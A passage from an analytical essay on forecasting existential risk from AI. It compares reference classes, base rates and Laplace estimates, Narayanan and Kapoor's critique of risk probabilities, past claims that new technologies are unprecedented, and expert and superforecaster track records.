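Many people distrust this kind of adjustment and would stay close to the base rate. In a 1993 essay, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished the *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of the case, from the *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Freitas-Groff quotes their claim that, when both are applied with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

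Kahneman had learned this from experience. He once put together a team to write a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools, and its members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman asked one member, an expert on school curricula, about similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

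In *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner give slightly different advice. The best forecasters in Tetlock's studies usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. Both approaches start from past cases, but Tetlock and Gardner's leaves room for arguments specific to AI.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, objects to using the outside view to end a discussion. He accepts the outside view for a student who says she will finish her homework ten days early. If she planned the same thing for her last three assignments and finished them a day or two before the deadline, she will probably do so again, whatever she says about this time being different. The next assignment resembles the earlier ones as closely as they resemble one another, and he compares it to drawing another ball "from the same barrel".

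Yudkowsky doesn't think self-improving AI belongs to any such set of similar cases, and he shows how much the forecast depends on which set people choose. One contributor to the same website had put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson had put it among the few great accelerations of growth. By his figures, the number of farmers doubled about every 860 years, while the industrial economy at first doubled every 58 years and now doubles roughly every 15. He extrapolated to a next phase with a doubling time of one or two weeks. Yudkowsky, who calls this exchange "reference class tennis", would himself choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, after which very little went on as before.

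Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the conversation. He sees inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and thinks what matters is how well grounded one's concepts are. Another commenter pointed out that someone can expect an argument to be weak and still be willing to hear it.

The list of 24 technologies falls between homework, where base rates work well, and the origin of life, where they don't. In most respects, AI differs from the computer far less than the computer differs from the water wheel, so AI's newness alone is not a reason to dismiss the list. But the past technologies all needed human work, and AI may not. I therefore think the outside view is a good guide to how fast AI will spread or how often AI projects will run late, but a weaker guide to what happens if AI removes the need for people.

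Hanson's figures also show that long records can mislead. A forecaster in 1730 who relied on thousands of years of farming would have expected the economy to take centuries to double. The same method would have worked in nearly every earlier period, but it would have badly underestimated the faster growth that was just beginning.

### Which cases and which outcome?

Freitas-Groff defends reference classes against the charge of "reference class tennis". He thinks some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low figure. His extinction estimates range widely, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table breaks them down by class, giving his average for extinction within fifty years, weighted by how credible he finds each estimate.

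| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species after a much more capable species appears | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Past threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known threats of extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The highest arithmetic mean for any class is more than a thousand times the lowest. By comparison, cutting the list of technologies from 24 cases to five raises the Laplace estimate less than fourfold. Even within the species class, the arithmetic mean is about 13 times the geometric mean, so the estimate depends greatly on how one combines the figures.

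For the class of species, the spread in estimates comes from the choice of which species to count, since the extinction data stay the same. About half of the species of *megafauna*, the very large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, that suggests a very high risk. Counting all eight living species of great ape as intelligent newcomers, seven of which apparently drove no species extinct, lowers the average to 6%. Counting all 450 or so species of primate lowers it to 0.1%.

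Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the reference class of species and much less to past inventions, although most people would look first at inventions. He concludes that estimates of existential risk in the single digits or low double digits are consistent with past cases. That contradicts people who dismiss the risk as science fiction and gives little support to those who think extinction is nearly certain. Existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control, which he thinks is more likely than extinction but less likely than AI running a large part of the economy.

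He also found a detail that could serve as an argument rather than a base rate. Humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside them or their ancestors for much longer. The speed of arrival apparently mattered a great deal. If the same is true of societies adapting to technologies, slow adoption of AI would be a reason for optimism, and a sudden jump in its abilities would be a reason for worry.

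The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of cases, so one can accept past technologies as the right class and still doubt that they are reassuring. Many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them, and death rates in some British industrial towns rose during the early nineteenth century. These changes don't count as failures here, because people in general didn't lose their influence for good. But failure could instead mean leaving most of the people directly affected worse off for at least a generation. If only farming and the factory system failed in this sense, the Laplace estimate for 24 independent cases would be 3/26, or 12%. A historian could probably find more such failures.

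The base rate is still uncertain even after we choose a class and an outcome. The independent cases are so few, and differ so much, that people's views about what AI changes can easily outweigh it. In the first table above, with five effective cases, increasing the ratio from 2 to 10 raises the risk from 25% to 63%.

### Should anyone use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the range of estimates is a reason not to use them, at least in public policy. They write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, using a reliable theory, or appealing to personal judgment. They reject all three for human extinction from AI.

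Narayanan and Kapoor object that past cases are useful only to the extent that they resemble the next one. Coin tosses resemble one another almost perfectly. An insurer's estimate of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it compares, which is good enough for selling insurance. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. Tetlock has said that a Greek exit from the euro could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties, or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI resembles past cases far less than any of these events do, and that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI.

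Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate from them. Nobody has a comparable theory of societies and technology, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

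Narayanan and Kapoor show that we can't use forecasters' track records to decide whom to trust about very small risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is just as good, except that he never gives a probability below 1%. Showing reliably which of them was better would take about a hundred million predictions under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster could greatly exaggerate every tiny risk without anyone noticing.

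This last problem is less serious for the risks considered here, because 4% and 14% are easier to tell apart than one in a million and 1%. A few dozen comparable outcomes would usually be enough. But a few dozen new transitions would take as long as all of history, so the practical problem remains.

If no reference class supports a usable probability, the reassuring 3.8% is unusable too. One reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, asking whether uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the essay that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof, because governments would use high estimates to justify restricting what people may do with AI, and in a liberal democracy they must be able to defend such restrictions to the people affected. That argument is about who should have to justify a policy, and it isn't evidence that the risk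 is lower. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others check who predicts well and can complement scenarios and verbal predictions. This is a good defense of numbers for questions that will have an answer in a few years. For a permanent loss of influence, numbers may mainly help people see where they disagree. If someone says 13% because they give an argument a 20% chance of being right, a critic can dispute the 20%.

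### How have such claims and forecasts turned out?

People who say that AI is unlike anything before it belong to a long tradition. Fisher and Severini describe the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal extraction was doubling regularly and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from this. He later extended the law to human thought and wrongly predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1912, the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi said that wireless would make war impossible. The First World War began two years later. In the late 1990s, many investors believed that the internet had made the old rules of business obsolete, and the crash that followed ruined some of them.

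Some of these claims were right. People who said in 1945 that the atomic bomb was different in kind from earlier weapons were correct, even though the nuclear war that many of them expected hasn't happened. There doesn't seem to be a systematic list of such claims, so anyone who quotes a success rate for them is relying on memory. That probably makes the rate look too low, because failed predictions make better stories and successful ones soon seem obvious.

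The natural way to use such a record is to adjust the chance that the argument about AI is right. Suppose a historian found 20 claims that a technology would break with all precedent, and one was correct. Laplace's formula would give the next such claim a 2/22, or 9%, chance of being correct. If the risk would be 50% were the claim about AI correct, the total risk would be 8% with 24 independent past transitions and 18% with five. Past false alarms lower the estimate, but not all the way to the base rate.

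The failed claims aren't independent either. Fisher and Severini trace modern predictions of a "singularity", a point at which technological progress transforms humanity, through a line of writers who extrapolated from exponential growth. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil both drew on the regular improvement of computer chips. If all such predictions share one bad assumption, their failure is a strong reason to distrust that assumption, but little reason to distrust an argument that doesn't use it. The argument by Kulveit and his colleagues requires only that AI eventually does most human work, whether or not progress is exponential.

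Forecasters who expected AI to progress at an ordinary pace have a poor record too. In the 2022 tournament, the typical superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the typical expert gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. By the odds rule, this result favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, on this question. Narayanan and Kapoor had written a year earlier that anyone who gave the tournament's risk estimates some credence should prefer the superforecasters' estimates.

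But it was only one result, and both groups thought it unlikely. The tournament's other questions about AI tests aren't fully independent of it, because the same advances in training raised scores on all of them. Forecasters who got several of these questions wrong may have done so because of a single mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of experts who answer questions about AI repeatedly over three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies warn about. About half of the variation in the experts' answers comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Question wording can also cause problems. The institute revised its report after an error over a question that involved predicting what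 other people would conclude, according to updates to its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel's more recent forecasts are about the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked panellists for the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. It is too early to score these forecasts. The median superforecaster expects AI to reach the same success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does, so the superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group on this question.

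Researchers' forecasts have also moved a long way in a short time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, compares two large surveys of AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. These outcomes sound similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the question. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how reliable any forecaster is.

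All of these forecasts are about what AI can do, while the argument from past technologies is about how societies adapt. Someone could have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that institutions will cope with AI. Faster progress makes it more likely that AI will replace most human work within a given period and leaves less time to react, but it doesn't show what would happen to people's influence afterwards.

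To test beliefs about adaptation, a panel would have to predict outcomes such as wages' share of national income or the share of tax revenue that comes from workers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour similar forecasts, and mention changes in the labour market and military spending on AI, though they admit that such outcomes are harder to define than a test score.
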